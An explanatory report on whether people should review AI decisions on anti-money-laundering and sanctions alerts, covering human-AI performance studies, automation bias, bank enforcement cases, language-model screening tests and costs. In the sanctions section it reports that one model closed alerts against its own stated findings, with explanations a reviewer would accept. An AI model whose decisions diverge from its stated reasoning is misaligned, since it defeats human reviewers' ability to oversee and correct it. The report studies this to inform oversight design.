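A reviewer can correct the AI's bad advice but can also reject its good advice. To measure the net effect, researchers compare how the person and the AI perform together with how each performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

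People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

- **When people were better than the AI,** the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone.
- **When the AI was better than people,** the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

One set of experiments with the same design shows both results. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why people improved on the AI's accuracy with the birds but reduced it with the hotel reviews.

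The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance. Closing or escalating an alert is a choice between options, while writing the narrative of a suspicious activity report counts as creating something. A bank might therefore gain more from having people and AI work together on reports than on alert decisions.

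Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, the results closely match those of 2024, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

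Neither review can show whether a particular bank should keep its reviewers. The results varied widely between experiments, and most performance measures don't give more weight to a missed launderer than to a needless escalation. A bank would first have to know whether its reviewers or its AI make better decisions alone. This could change as the AI improves, so a review step that used to raise accuracy could start to lower it.

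### How many alerts does the reviewer rescue?

In the invented queue of 100,000 alerts, 3,000 are reportable, and the AI wrongly recommends closing 300 of them. A reviewer with an 80% detection rate who judges these 300 independently would catch 240. If seeing the advice lowers that rate to 20%, the reviewer would catch only 60, and the bank would miss another 180 reportable alerts because of automation bias. The phishing trial suggests a smaller effect. At its detection rates of 83% and 54%, reviewers would catch 249 alerts without the advice and 162 with it.

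The AI's misses may well be harder for a person to catch than other reportable alerts, and the figure of 240 assumes they aren't. A launderer who looks like an ordinary shopkeeper could fool both the model and the reviewer. If independent reviewers could catch only 40% of these 300 alerts, reviewers who saw the AI's advice would correct only 120 even without automation bias. A low correction rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers defer to the AI. To find out whether they do, a bank would have to compare them with reviewers who judge the same alerts without the advice.

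Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. Suppose the AI correctly recommends escalating the other 2,700 reportable alerts and wrongly recommends escalating 4,850 innocent ones. The table compares three reviewers. The independent reviewer ignores the AI's advice and escalates 80% of reportable alerts and 5% of innocent ones. The deferential reviewer escalates 20% of the reportable alerts the AI missed and 1% of the innocent alerts the AI recommends closing. This reviewer also overturns 5% of the AI's correct recommendations to escalate and half of its wrong ones. The third reviewer always agrees with the AI.

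| | Independent | Deferential | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable alerts rescued, out of 300 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Correct escalations overturned, out of 2,700 | 540 | 135 | 0 |
| **Reportable alerts escalated** | **2,400** | **2,625** | **2,700** |
| Wrong escalations overturned, out of 4,850 | 4,610 | 2,425 | 0 |
| Innocent alerts escalated against advice, out of 92,150 | 4,610 | 920 | 0 |
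| **Innocent alerts escalated** | **4,850** | **3,345** | **4,850** |

The independent reviewer reverses about 94% of the AI's wrong recommendations but finds the fewest reportable alerts of the three reviewers. The deferential reviewer has a correction rate of only 48%, yet finds more reportable alerts and escalates fewer innocent ones. A high correction rate therefore means little if the reviewer also overturns many correct recommendations, since someone who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would have a correction rate of 100% while overturning every correct recommendation.

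The best reviewer would have both strengths, catching 240 of the AI's 300 misses and overturning none of its 2,700 correct escalations, for a total of 2,940 reportable alerts found. If a reviewer catches a share r of the misses and overturns a share w of the correct escalations, the total changes by 300r − 2,700w, so review increases it only if w is less than r/9. A reviewer who catches 80% of the misses must therefore overturn fewer than 8.9% of the correct escalations to increase the total, and one who catches 20% must overturn fewer than 2.2%.

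As the AI improves, reviewers can overturn a smaller share of its correct escalations before review lowers the total number of reportable alerts found. If the AI found 99% of reportable alerts, a reviewer who caught 80% of the ones it missed would still lower the total by overturning more than about 0.8% of its correct escalations.

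## What is missed when alerts are closed or suppressed without review?

A reviewer who follows the AI too readily may still find more laundering than no reviewer. The best evidence comes from firms where nobody read certain alerts or payments until later. Regulators have penalised three such firms, U.S. Bank, Merrill Lynch and Metro Bank. At U.S. Bank, investigators read samples of alerts that the bank normally ignored and filed suspicious activity reports on about half.

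No AI investigated alerts in these cases, so they don't show how often AI would get an alert wrong. Tests of AI working alone give a rough idea. In name screening, language models wrongly closed the alerts on about 2% of sanctioned people. In transaction monitoring, they missed 25% to 40% of the suspicious alerts.

### U.S. Bank's limits on alerts

From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, monitored payments with software called SearchSpace. Its Security Blanket tool scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals each month. The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called Queries.

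According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the vendor of the monitoring software, Security Blanket, recommended setting it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. Although the bank was growing, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also limited the number of alerts from the six Queries that produced the most. An account with a high score could therefore escape review because enough other accounts scored higher. Another setting prevented an account that had set off a Query from setting off another for 90 days, even if the bank had reported the customer after the first alert.

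The bank set these limits to match its staffing. By 2007 an employee had noted that the number of Query alerts the team worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators, or 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). It also paid investigators less than its competitors did, so experienced ones often left.

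The bank knew that the limits caused it to miss suspicious activity. From 2007, its investigators reviewed samples of alerts just below the Query limits. In November 2011, its staff looked back at the past year's tests. The U.S. Department of Justice says that between 30% and 80% of the transactions reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report, while FinCEN gives an average of 50%. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

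The bank's anti-money-laundering officer had already written in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's supervisor, had repeatedly warned against matching monitoring to staff size. But compliance employees avoided telling the OCC about the limits, and in 2013 the chief compliance officer removed mention of the limits from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after the OCC asked questions.

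A consultant then examined samples of accounts below the limits. Under a later agreement with the OCC, the bank also re-examined several six-month periods, which is called a look-back. The results differ greatly:

| What the bank or consultant examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Bank's tests just below the Query limits, year to November 2011 | 30% to 80% led to a report |
| Consultant's sample of 68 accounts below the Query limits | 26 (38%) had no reasonable explanation |
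| Consultant's sample of 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 21 (22%) had no reasonable explanation |
| Consultant's estimate for a Security Blanket limit of 1,000 a month instead of 500, April 2006 to December 2008 | 561 more reports, or about 3.4 per 100 extra alerts |
| Look-back that produced 24,179 new alerts | 2,121 reports, or 8.8 per 100 alerts |

The figure of 3.4 assumes that the higher limit would have added 500 alerts in each of the 33 months. The bank's own tests probably gave the highest figures because they covered the alerts closest to the limits, and alerts further down the ranking should contain fewer reportable cases. The look-back also extended beyond suppressed alerts to high-risk customers and to Western Union transfers that the software had never monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the 2,121 late reports to suppressed alerts.

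Even 3.4 reports per 100 alerts is close to the four per 100 at the nineteen large American banks. The alerts that U.S. Bank ignored were about as likely to lead to a report as those that other banks reviewed, and the ones nearest the limits were far more likely to. This is strong evidence that cutting review can leave a lot of suspicious activity unreported, though a report is one reviewer's opinion. Investigators who were testing whether a limit was too strict might also have reported customers more readily than usual.

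The losses would be smaller at a bank that already reviews most of its alerts. U.S. Bank's limits were so tight that, in one review of wire transfers in June 2013, it had reviewed fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers who had set off alerts (some perhaps counted twice). Auto-closing the lowest-scoring fifth of a queue is much less drastic, and the European bank that did something similar had a team check the closures.

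U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million and admitted that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000, because subordinates and regulators had warned him about the limits on the number of alerts.

### Low scores at Merrill Lynch

The brokerage Merrill Lynch relied on monitoring software run by its parent, Bank of America. The software combined related warnings into "event groups" and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026). The commission fined Merrill $7.5 million on 29 June 2026 for failing to file reports.

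Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the threshold of 20 to estimate how many would lead to a report. From at least April 2020, they knew that some would. In some instances, groups below the threshold were more likely to lead to a report than groups above it. The firms left the threshold unchanged until December 2023.

That result points to a different fault from the one at U.S. Bank. If a score ranks cases well, the cases below a threshold should be less suspicious than those above it, and the bank only has to decide where to set the threshold. The score is ranking cases badly if some low-scoring groups are more suspicious than high-scoring ones. Merrill could have lowered its threshold to 15 and still reviewed weak cases while missing stronger ones that scored 10.

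The software also scored warnings from employees, so a broker's suspicion could go unread if its group scored below 20. Each warning expired after 13 months if its group never reached that threshold. The SEC doesn't say how often this happened and gives no percentages from the samples. It says only that Merrill failed to file "numerous" reports, concerning hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill settled without admitting the findings. Bank of America told Private Banker International that it continually reviews and improves its systems.

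### Missing payments at Metro Bank

At the British bank Metro, a software error hid payments from monitoring, rather than a limit or threshold. The bank started using automated monitoring in June 2016, but if customers used an account on the day they opened it, the software left their payments unmonitored until something else updated the account record. The error affected about 166,000 accounts, and Metro found it only in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system.

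According to the FCA, the error and other data problems left more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, unmonitored by December 2020. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million in November 2024. Metro had no regular check that every payment reached the software. Junior staff had noticed in 2017 and 2018 that some data was missing. A committee agreed in January 2018 to investigate, but the final minutes omitted the decision, and the committee didn't discuss the problem again until April 2019.

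When Metro later reviewed the affected customers, it filed 153 suspicious activity reports and told 43 customers that it was closing their accounts. It had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same group, about nine in ten of the total. This suggests that other checks, such as staff referrals, had already flagged many of these customers. But the earlier reports may have concerned other payments, and the bank didn't finish the review until 2022, years after much of the money had moved.

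The three firms kept activity from reviewers in different ways, but at each of them managers had a chance to correct the problem earlier:

| | What kept activity from reviewers | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Alert limits, the 90-day rule and some missing data | Fitted the limits to staffing and stopped the tests |
| Merrill Lynch | A score threshold | Kept the threshold for over three years despite the samples |
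| Metro Bank | Missing data | Dropped a planned investigation |

None of these cases involved an AI that studied an alert and reached the wrong conclusion. Merrill's software came closest, because it gave some suspicious groups low scores, but people chose the threshold and kept it after seeing the evidence. An AI agent that could read every alert might have removed U.S. Bank's reason for limiting alerts. It wouldn't have helped at Metro, where the payments never reached the monitoring software and so couldn't raise an alert.

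### Can AI tell who is on a sanctions list?

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the most useful test of AI working alone on name-screening alerts. Huyut created 12,200 fictional bank customer records, 1,200 of them for people on the British or EU sanctions lists. Some of these records gave the name in a Turkish spelling, with typing errors or without a middle name, and half had a slightly wrong date of birth. The other customers were not on the lists, but many shared a name or a date of birth with someone who was.

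Conventional matching software raised the alerts, and three language models then decided each one under a written policy. They could close an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was really a different name. Small differences in dates and spelling didn't count. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted:

| | Sanctioned customers wrongly closed, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, out of 1,653 |
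|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

The first column leaves out sanctioned customers to whom Huyut had accidentally given dates that really did conflict with the list. When these customers are included, the rule missed about as many people as the models did, and the models passed the safety test Huyut set in advance. All three failed it when these customers were left out.

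The models saved a great deal of work because they could recognise when similar surnames belonged to different people. But each missed sanctioned people for a different reason. DeepSeek usually treated a small difference in dates as a conflict, against the policy. Huyut notes that language models made the same mistake in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public test of whether two sanctions records describe the same person or organisation. Gemma mostly mistook variants in spelling or word order for different names. Reviewers at TD Bank made a similar mistake when they dismissed a sanctioned customer whose file lacked a middle name.

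In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly identified the name and date as compatible with the list but closed the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Software could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the model's findings with its decision.

The matching software missed more sanctioned people than any of the models did. It raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200, and it found only 69% of those whose Arabic names were given in a Turkish spelling. A bank worried about AI closing alerts might therefore gain more by first improving the software that raises them.

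Human reviewers didn't decide the same alerts, so we can't tell whether they would have missed more or less than around 2%. Real customers' data may also be messier than invented data. But Huyut used fairly small models and switched off their extended reasoning, so larger models might do better.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) reports more favourable results on an easier version of the problem. The two US Federal Reserve economists gave language models 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses and asked how likely each pair was to match. The larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional matching method and found 11% more true ones.

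That comparison is with software that raises alerts, not with people who resolve them. Half the pairs were true matches, which are extremely rare in a bank. Allen and Hatfield also left out people's names, partly because sanctions lists contain so many transliterations, and took their data from only ten countries, all using the Latin alphabet. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the near-matches, which could have made them easier for language models to judge. The results suggest that AI could spare reviewers many pointless alerts, but they don't suggest that it could replace the reviewers.

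The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than conventional matching, so Allen and Hatfield tried sending them only the uncertain pairs. Conventional software dismissed any pair that scored below 45 out of 100, which cut the running time by almost half with no loss of accuracy. A bank that copied this design would again have a threshold below which pairs get no further check. It would need to keep testing that threshold on its own customers, since the cutoff of 45 worked for mostly European and American organisations.

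### Can AI tell what is suspicious?

Transaction monitoring looks much harder for AI. In the experiment by Torres and colleagues, a language model given limited information about each alert found 60% of the suspicious ones, and only 31% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. It did worse than older machine-learning methods. When the model could retrieve evidence and had its reasoning checked, it found 75% of the suspicious alerts, and about 53% of those it escalated were suspicious, based on its F1 score of 0.62.

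If that system closed alerts by itself in the invented queue, it would wrongly close 750 of the 3,000 reportable ones. The number at a real bank could be higher or lower, because Torres and colleagues used synthetic alerts and compared the system with other software rather than with human reviewers. Their test dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

The tests are quite different, but the gap between 2% missed in name screening and 25% in transaction monitoring is still large enough to matter. In Huyut's test, the two records contained the facts needed to decide, whereas in transaction monitoring the fact that matters may be missing, such as whether a customer who deposits $3,000 in cash ten times runs an ice-cream stall. The improvement from 60% to 75% suggests that much depends on what evidence the AI can obtain. A bank could reasonably let AI close some name-screening alerts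 before it trusts the same AI with payments.

### Starling's 17-second agent

Starling Bank has gone further than these tests can justify, at least based on what it has published. Its agent investigates and decides an alert within 17 seconds. The agent runs inside the bank's core system, so it can look up a customer's past behaviour and payments. That should help with the missing evidence, but only if the evidence is in Starling's own records.

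Seventeen seconds isn't a warning sign in itself. The models in Huyut's test typically answered in 1.4 to 9.4 seconds, and a computer can read a long file much faster than a person. But speed tells us nothing about how many reportable alerts the agent closes. The Paypers lists several things that Starling hasn't made public:

- how far people review the agent's decisions
- whether it runs on Starling's own model or another company's
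- how many alerts it handles, and how many are false alarms
- how long investigations took before

Neither Starling nor the FCA appears to have answered these questions since. If people re-read a good share of the alerts the agent closes, Starling could find the agent's mistakes, as U.S. Bank found its own until it stopped checking. If nobody re-reads them, wrong closures could go unnoticed for years.

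Starling's record is a reason to ask what is missed. The FCA fined it £29 million in 2024 for failings in sanctions screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The Paypers reported that the bank had screened customers against only part of the British sanctions list until early 2023, and that it had no formal method for testing its screening systems. These failings happened before Starling introduced the agent, and it may test its software much better now. Its chief executive said in May 2026 that the bank was leaving the restrictions the FCA had imposed in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026).

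Most British financial firms seem to give their agents less independence. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made (The Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA published its expectations for such systems in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). Its main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest for customers (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Wrongly closing an alert involves none of these, but it can let a launderer keep moving money.

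## What does reviewing every alert cost, and what does automation save?

Reviewing alerts makes up roughly a fifth of banks' direct spending on fighting money laundering, judging by a small official sample of American banks. Consultants report that AI has cut the human time involved by 40% or 50%, and the larger savings that banks and vendors quote are mostly forecasts. The benefit of human review is harder to estimate. At ten minutes per alert, it could take reviewers 56 or 222 hours to catch one alert that the AI wrongly closed, depending on how often they notice such errors.

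### What share of the bill goes on alerts?

Most of the large cost totals for anti-money-laundering work include more than reviewing alerts. Anti-money-laundering checks cost Dutch banks €1.6 billion in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026). DutchNews (2026) reports that about one in five Dutch bank employees works on these checks. Dutch banks filed more than 530,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from nearly 250,000 in 2020, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026). Dividing the 2024 cost by the number of reports gives about €3,000 per report, but the money also pays for vetting customers.

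The software firm FIS quotes a LexisNexis estimate that the cost in the United States is $35 billion to $40 billion a year, according to The Paypers (2026). Both companies benefit if the cost looks high, because LexisNexis sells compliance data and software and FIS sells an agent meant to reduce the cost.

For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected 2018 costs from 11 banks and credit unions of very different sizes. Work on suspicious activity averaged 25% of direct compliance costs. About 83% of that went on monitoring and investigating alerts, and only 7% on completing and filing reports. Multiplying the two averages gives about 21% of direct costs for alerts. Customer due diligence took 29%, and GAO counted software separately. GAO warns that the 11 institutions don't represent the whole industry.

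Banks' cost per suspicious activity report ranged from about $300 to almost $18,000. The bank with the lowest cost mostly reported customers who had split their cash deposits, and each report took under two hours. The bank with the highest cost filed only two reports, both on possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

Another bank in the sample reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. At GAO's figure of $4,088 per report, it spent about $37,000, or $5 per alert. FinCEN estimates that an hour of work, including benefits, costs about $31 for a clerk and $50 for a compliance officer, so $5 would pay for six to ten minutes. The average first review of an alert must have been shorter, because the $5 also covers the 60 investigations.

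FinCEN used those wages in its national estimate, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). It assumed that deciding whether an escalated case deserves a report takes 20 minutes. For 2019, that came to about 1.9 million hours and $92 million. Documenting the decisions not to file took another 1.3 million hours and $39 million, though FinCEN and the bank regulators have since told banks they can skip this work. The estimate excludes the first review of alerts, when reviewers close most of them, because FinCEN didn't have the data.

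Vendors' figures for the time per alert vary widely. Madhu Nadig of Flagright told PYMNTS that an investigation takes "something like five minutes". KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* gives 45 minutes for preparation alone, presumably for cases that need a fuller investigation. Ten minutes is a reasonable round number for a first review, though it may be high.

### When alerts outrun reviewers

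Besides adding to wages, reviewing every alert can create a backlog. A team that can handle 1,000 alerts a week but receives 1,100 will be 5,200 alerts behind after a year. If it works through them in order, a new alert will then wait more than five weeks for review.

Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App, fell much further behind. Its backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate, and it had introduced monitoring tools that raised more. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days after an alert to start an investigation and 129 days to file a report. Some reports took over a year. Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days to recommend whether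 to file.

A reviewer may decide correctly on an alert after 70 days, but the customer has had 70 days to move the money. The 30-day filing deadline does little to prevent this, because an unread alert doesn't start the clock. NYDFS still treated the backlog as a failure of Block's programme, and Block paid $40 million for this and other shortcomings. The order gives no error rate for Block's reviewers.

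NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unread alerts by the end of 2021. Monthly transactions that year reached 25 times their January 2020 level. Coinbase hired over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the backlog, and in April 2022 it told NYDFS that the backlog was resolved.

Coinbase's own quality assurance found serious problems in March. In May the company hired an audit firm to check the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts the firm sampled failed. The failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of one kind from one contractor, and 73% in a sample from another.

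These failure rates don't measure how often alerts were wrongly closed. NYDFS doesn't define a failure, and an alert might fail because the contractor left out a required step, even if the customer was innocent. Coinbase picked these three contractors because it already had doubts about them, so other contractors may have done better. But the results were bad enough that Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 of the alerts again. At ten minutes each, that would take about 8,700 hours.

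NYDFS also found possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase initially missed because of the backlog. The company filed some reports more than six months after learning of the suspicious activity. It paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

In April 2022, the clean-up looked like a success when judged by the number of closed alerts. A bank that lets AI agents clear its backlog could make the same mistake faster. Nadig says agents can close the low-risk part of a 100,000-alert backlog "in a matter of minutes", but that speed is not evidence that the closures are right.

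Slow review also affects innocent customers, for example when a bank holds a payment until someone resolves a sanctions match. The Netherlands Court of Audit found indications that people and businesses face needlessly strict checks and even discrimination. More staff would shorten the wait but wouldn't make unnecessary checks useful.

### Savings that someone has seen, and savings that someone expects

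The consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time in transaction monitoring investigations by more than 40%, The Tribune reports. In the projects McKinsey took part in, productivity about doubled with equal or better quality, according to *McKinsey* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site CafeF. Most of those projects were at European banks in 2025 and 2026. McKinsey earns money from such projects, so it has an interest in reporting good results, but its claims describe work that banks have done.

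There is less independent evidence, and it points to savings of a similar size or smaller. Employees in the Georgian bank experiment finished their tasks in about half the time with a chatbot, and auto-closing at the European bank reduced reviewers' workload by about 20%. According to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, AI that only supports staff raises productivity by 15% to 20%, but these gains often bring no financial benefit at scale.

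Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design its agent, projects the largest savings. It expects the agent to cut first-level review time by more than 90%, second-level investigation time by about 98%, and the time for writing a report's narrative by more than 80%. The Paypers notes that these are projections, which Amalgamated made by comparing its current work with what it expects the agent to do. BCG, another consultancy, says banks are "targeting" cost reductions of up to 50% in financial-crime compliance.

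Amalgamated's projection also implies that analysts will do much less thinking of their own. FIS cites research by AnChain.AI, a vendor of compliance software, which found that analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If that holds for first-level review, an agent that did all of this would save 60% at most. To save 90%, the bank must also cut the time analysts spend weighing the evidence by at least three-quarters. Analysts must still confirm each closure, but a ten-minute review would shrink to one minute, leaving them little time to find a reason to refuse.

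Checking the AI also costs money. McKinsey expects that banks may need to devote 30% to 50% of a network of AI agents to quality assurance and traceability, and the people who supervise those agents are an additional cost. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports McKinsey's cost breakdown for an agent doing a customer service task in banking. Human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost, and language model charges make up 20% to 25%.

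With those proportions, halving the model's price would reduce the total cost by 10% to 12.5%, while halving human oversight would reduce it by 35% to 37.5%. The proportions may differ for alert review, but the incentive to cut human oversight is probably the same. As models get cheaper, the reviewer becomes the most obvious remaining cost to cut. McKinsey suggests checking samples instead of every output as one way to save money, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about risk as well as efficiency.

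Banks are now planning job cuts based on the expected savings. DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025) reports that banks plan to use AI for routine work and cut a fifth of some 13,000 full-time jobs within two years. Those jobs cost €1.4 billion a year, or about €108,000 each, so the cuts would save around €280 million a year, before the cost of the AI, if they go as planned.

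Job cuts so far are hard to trace to the automation of alert review. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO had cut about 1,500 of the 5,200 jobs it planned to cut by the end of 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *ABN AMRO op dreef met grote reorganisatie* (2026). Its chief executive thinks AI can take over some of the work, but the cuts cover the whole bank. The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* lists transaction monitoring among the functions where banks are introducing AI. Neither article gives the number of reviewers replaced.

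The Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million in July 2026 because its monitoring of some high-risk customers had been "insufficiently critical, thorough and decisive", as Xinhua's *Dutch bank ABN AMRO fined over shortcomings in anti-money laundering framework* (2026) reports. The failings date from September 2023 to September 2024, before the bank announced the reorganisation, so they don't show that the job cuts did damage. At €108,000 per employee, the fine would pay for about 79 people for a year, so a bank that cut several hundred reviewers could pay a fine of that size every year and still save money.

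### What does it cost to rescue one alert?

Suppose an AI recommends closing 80,000 of a bank's 100,000 annual alerts and is wrong about 300 of them. (The AI in the earlier invented queue recommended closing more, about 92,000.) If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each recommended closure, the work takes about 13,300 hours a year, or roughly eight full-time jobs, and costs about $670,000 at $50 an hour.

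If reviewers catch 80% of the AI's wrong closures, they correct 240 alerts, which takes about 56 hours of review for each correction. If they defer to the AI and catch only 20%, they correct 60, at 222 hours each. At the 54% correction rate from the phishing trial, each correction would take 82 hours.

In general, the hours per rescued alert are t ÷ (60 × e × c), where t is the minutes per review, e the share of the AI's recommended closures that are wrong, and c the correction rate for those closures. Here e is 300 in 80,000, or 0.375%. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

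| | Hours per rescue if reviewers catch 80% | Hours per rescue if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes per alert, 300 wrong closures | 56 | 222 |
| 1 minute per alert, 300 wrong closures | 5.6 | 22 |
| 30 minutes per alert, 300 wrong closures | 167 | 667 |
| 10 minutes per alert, 750 wrong closures | 22 | 89 |
| 10 minutes per alert, 30 wrong closures | 556 | 2,222 |

Catching each mistake costs more when the AI is better, because reviewers read just as many files to find fewer mistakes. The 750 wrong closures correspond to the language model that missed a quarter of suspicious alerts in the test by Torres and colleagues. With an AI that weak, each mistake costs much less to catch.

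The correction rate probably rises with review time, since a reviewer will notice more in ten minutes than in one. Suppose one-minute reviews catch 20% of the wrong closures and ten-minute reviews catch 80%. One-minute reviews take 22 hours per wrong closure caught, compared with 56 for ten-minute reviews, but they leave 240 reportable alerts closed. Moving from one minute to ten takes 12,000 more hours and catches another 180 wrong closures, at 67 hours each. The bank therefore has to decide whether each additional catch is worth 67 hours, or about $3,300, which neither average shows.

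Nobody has a good figure for what it is worth to catch a wrongly closed alert. If reviewers' time costs $50 an hour, each catch costs about $2,800 if they find 80% of the wrong closures and $11,100 if they find 20%. The two largest banks in GAO's sample spent about $500 and $1,300 on staff and contractors for each report they filed in 2018. Even at the 80% rate, a catch therefore costs at least twice what either bank spent per report.

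Banks' reports can be valuable to the police. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used them, including reports on large cash transactions. But several agencies told GAO that they struggle to measure what any one report contributes to a case. The Dutch auditors likewise found that little is known about whether the checks work.

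The harm from missing an alert also depends on the kind of alert. Bank of Scotland's £160,000 fine over one sanctioned customer would have paid for thousands of hours of review. Failing to report a shopkeeper who hides some cash from the tax office may matter much less. An average across all alerts is therefore a poor guide to which ones a person should read.

### What else could reviewers do with 13,300 hours?

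Reviewers could instead read alerts that the bank now ignores. U.S. Bank's consultant estimated that a higher limit on alerts would have produced about 3.4 reports per 100 extra alerts. At ten minutes per alert, that is about five hours per report, compared with 56 hours to correct one of the AI's wrong closures. U.S. Bank's limits were unusually tight, so few banks would find as much. But if reviewers are equally good at both jobs, reading the extra alerts is a better use of their time as long as more than 0.375% are reportable. If reviewers catch 80% of reportable alerts on their own but only 20% of those the AI has marked for closure, that threshold drops below 0.1%.

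Reviewers could instead spend the freed hours on the 20,000 alerts that the AI recommends escalating, which would add 40 minutes to each. Suppose these include 2,700 reportable alerts, and reviewers wrongly close 20% of them, or 540. If the extra time halved that share, the bank would catch 270 more reportable alerts, compared with the 240 it would catch by having good reviewers check all 80,000 recommended closures. The halving is a guess, but the comparison shows that a bank can miss more reportable alerts by dividing its reviewers' time among all the alerts.

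### Should the law require a person to review every alert?

A bank saves money by reviewing fewer alerts, but most of the harm from wrongly closing one falls on other people, such as the victims of a drug gang. The bank may never learn that it helped the gang. Left to itself, a bank will therefore tend to spend too little on review, as U.S. Bank did when it limited the number of alerts to what its staff could review. A legal duty to review every alert would at least prevent a bank from reviewing none of them.

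Banks may also be able to afford to review every alert. At the three largest banks in GAO's sample, all direct spending on anti-money-laundering compliance averaged about 0.6% of operating expenses. If a fifth of that went on alerts, reviewing them cost just over 0.1% of operating expenses. This argument is weaker for Dutch banks, where a fifth of staff work on money-laundering checks.

The example's figure of 300 wrong closures also depends on the AI's error rate staying constant. If an AI has a blind spot, it can make the same mistake on every similar alert, and a launderer who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. People share blind spots too, as the dismissed matches at TD Bank show, but when a bank has many reviewers, one of them is more likely to notice something odd. An AI may also be inconsistent. McKinsey reports that in published evaluations, the least consistent agents gave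 a different answer to the same input about one time in four. According to CafeF, AI did worse on tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour was reasonable, which most transaction monitoring alerts require.

However, a law that requires a person to confirm every closure can't easily make that person read the file. If reviewers catch 20% of the AI's wrong closures, the example bank spends 13,300 hours and still misses 240 of the 300. It may also believe it is safe because a person has approved every decision. If those reviewers also escalate 1% of the 79,700 innocent alerts, they create about 800 wrong escalations, or about 13 for every wrong closure they catch.

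Requiring people to review every alert can also cause failures like those at Block and Coinbase. When alerts suddenly multiply, a firm that isn't allowed to close any automatically has to let them wait or hire people faster than it can train them. It also has a reason to make its software less sensitive, because each additional alert takes staff another ten minutes. Cheap automated review would weaken that incentive and let a bank examine payments that it couldn't afford to have people read.

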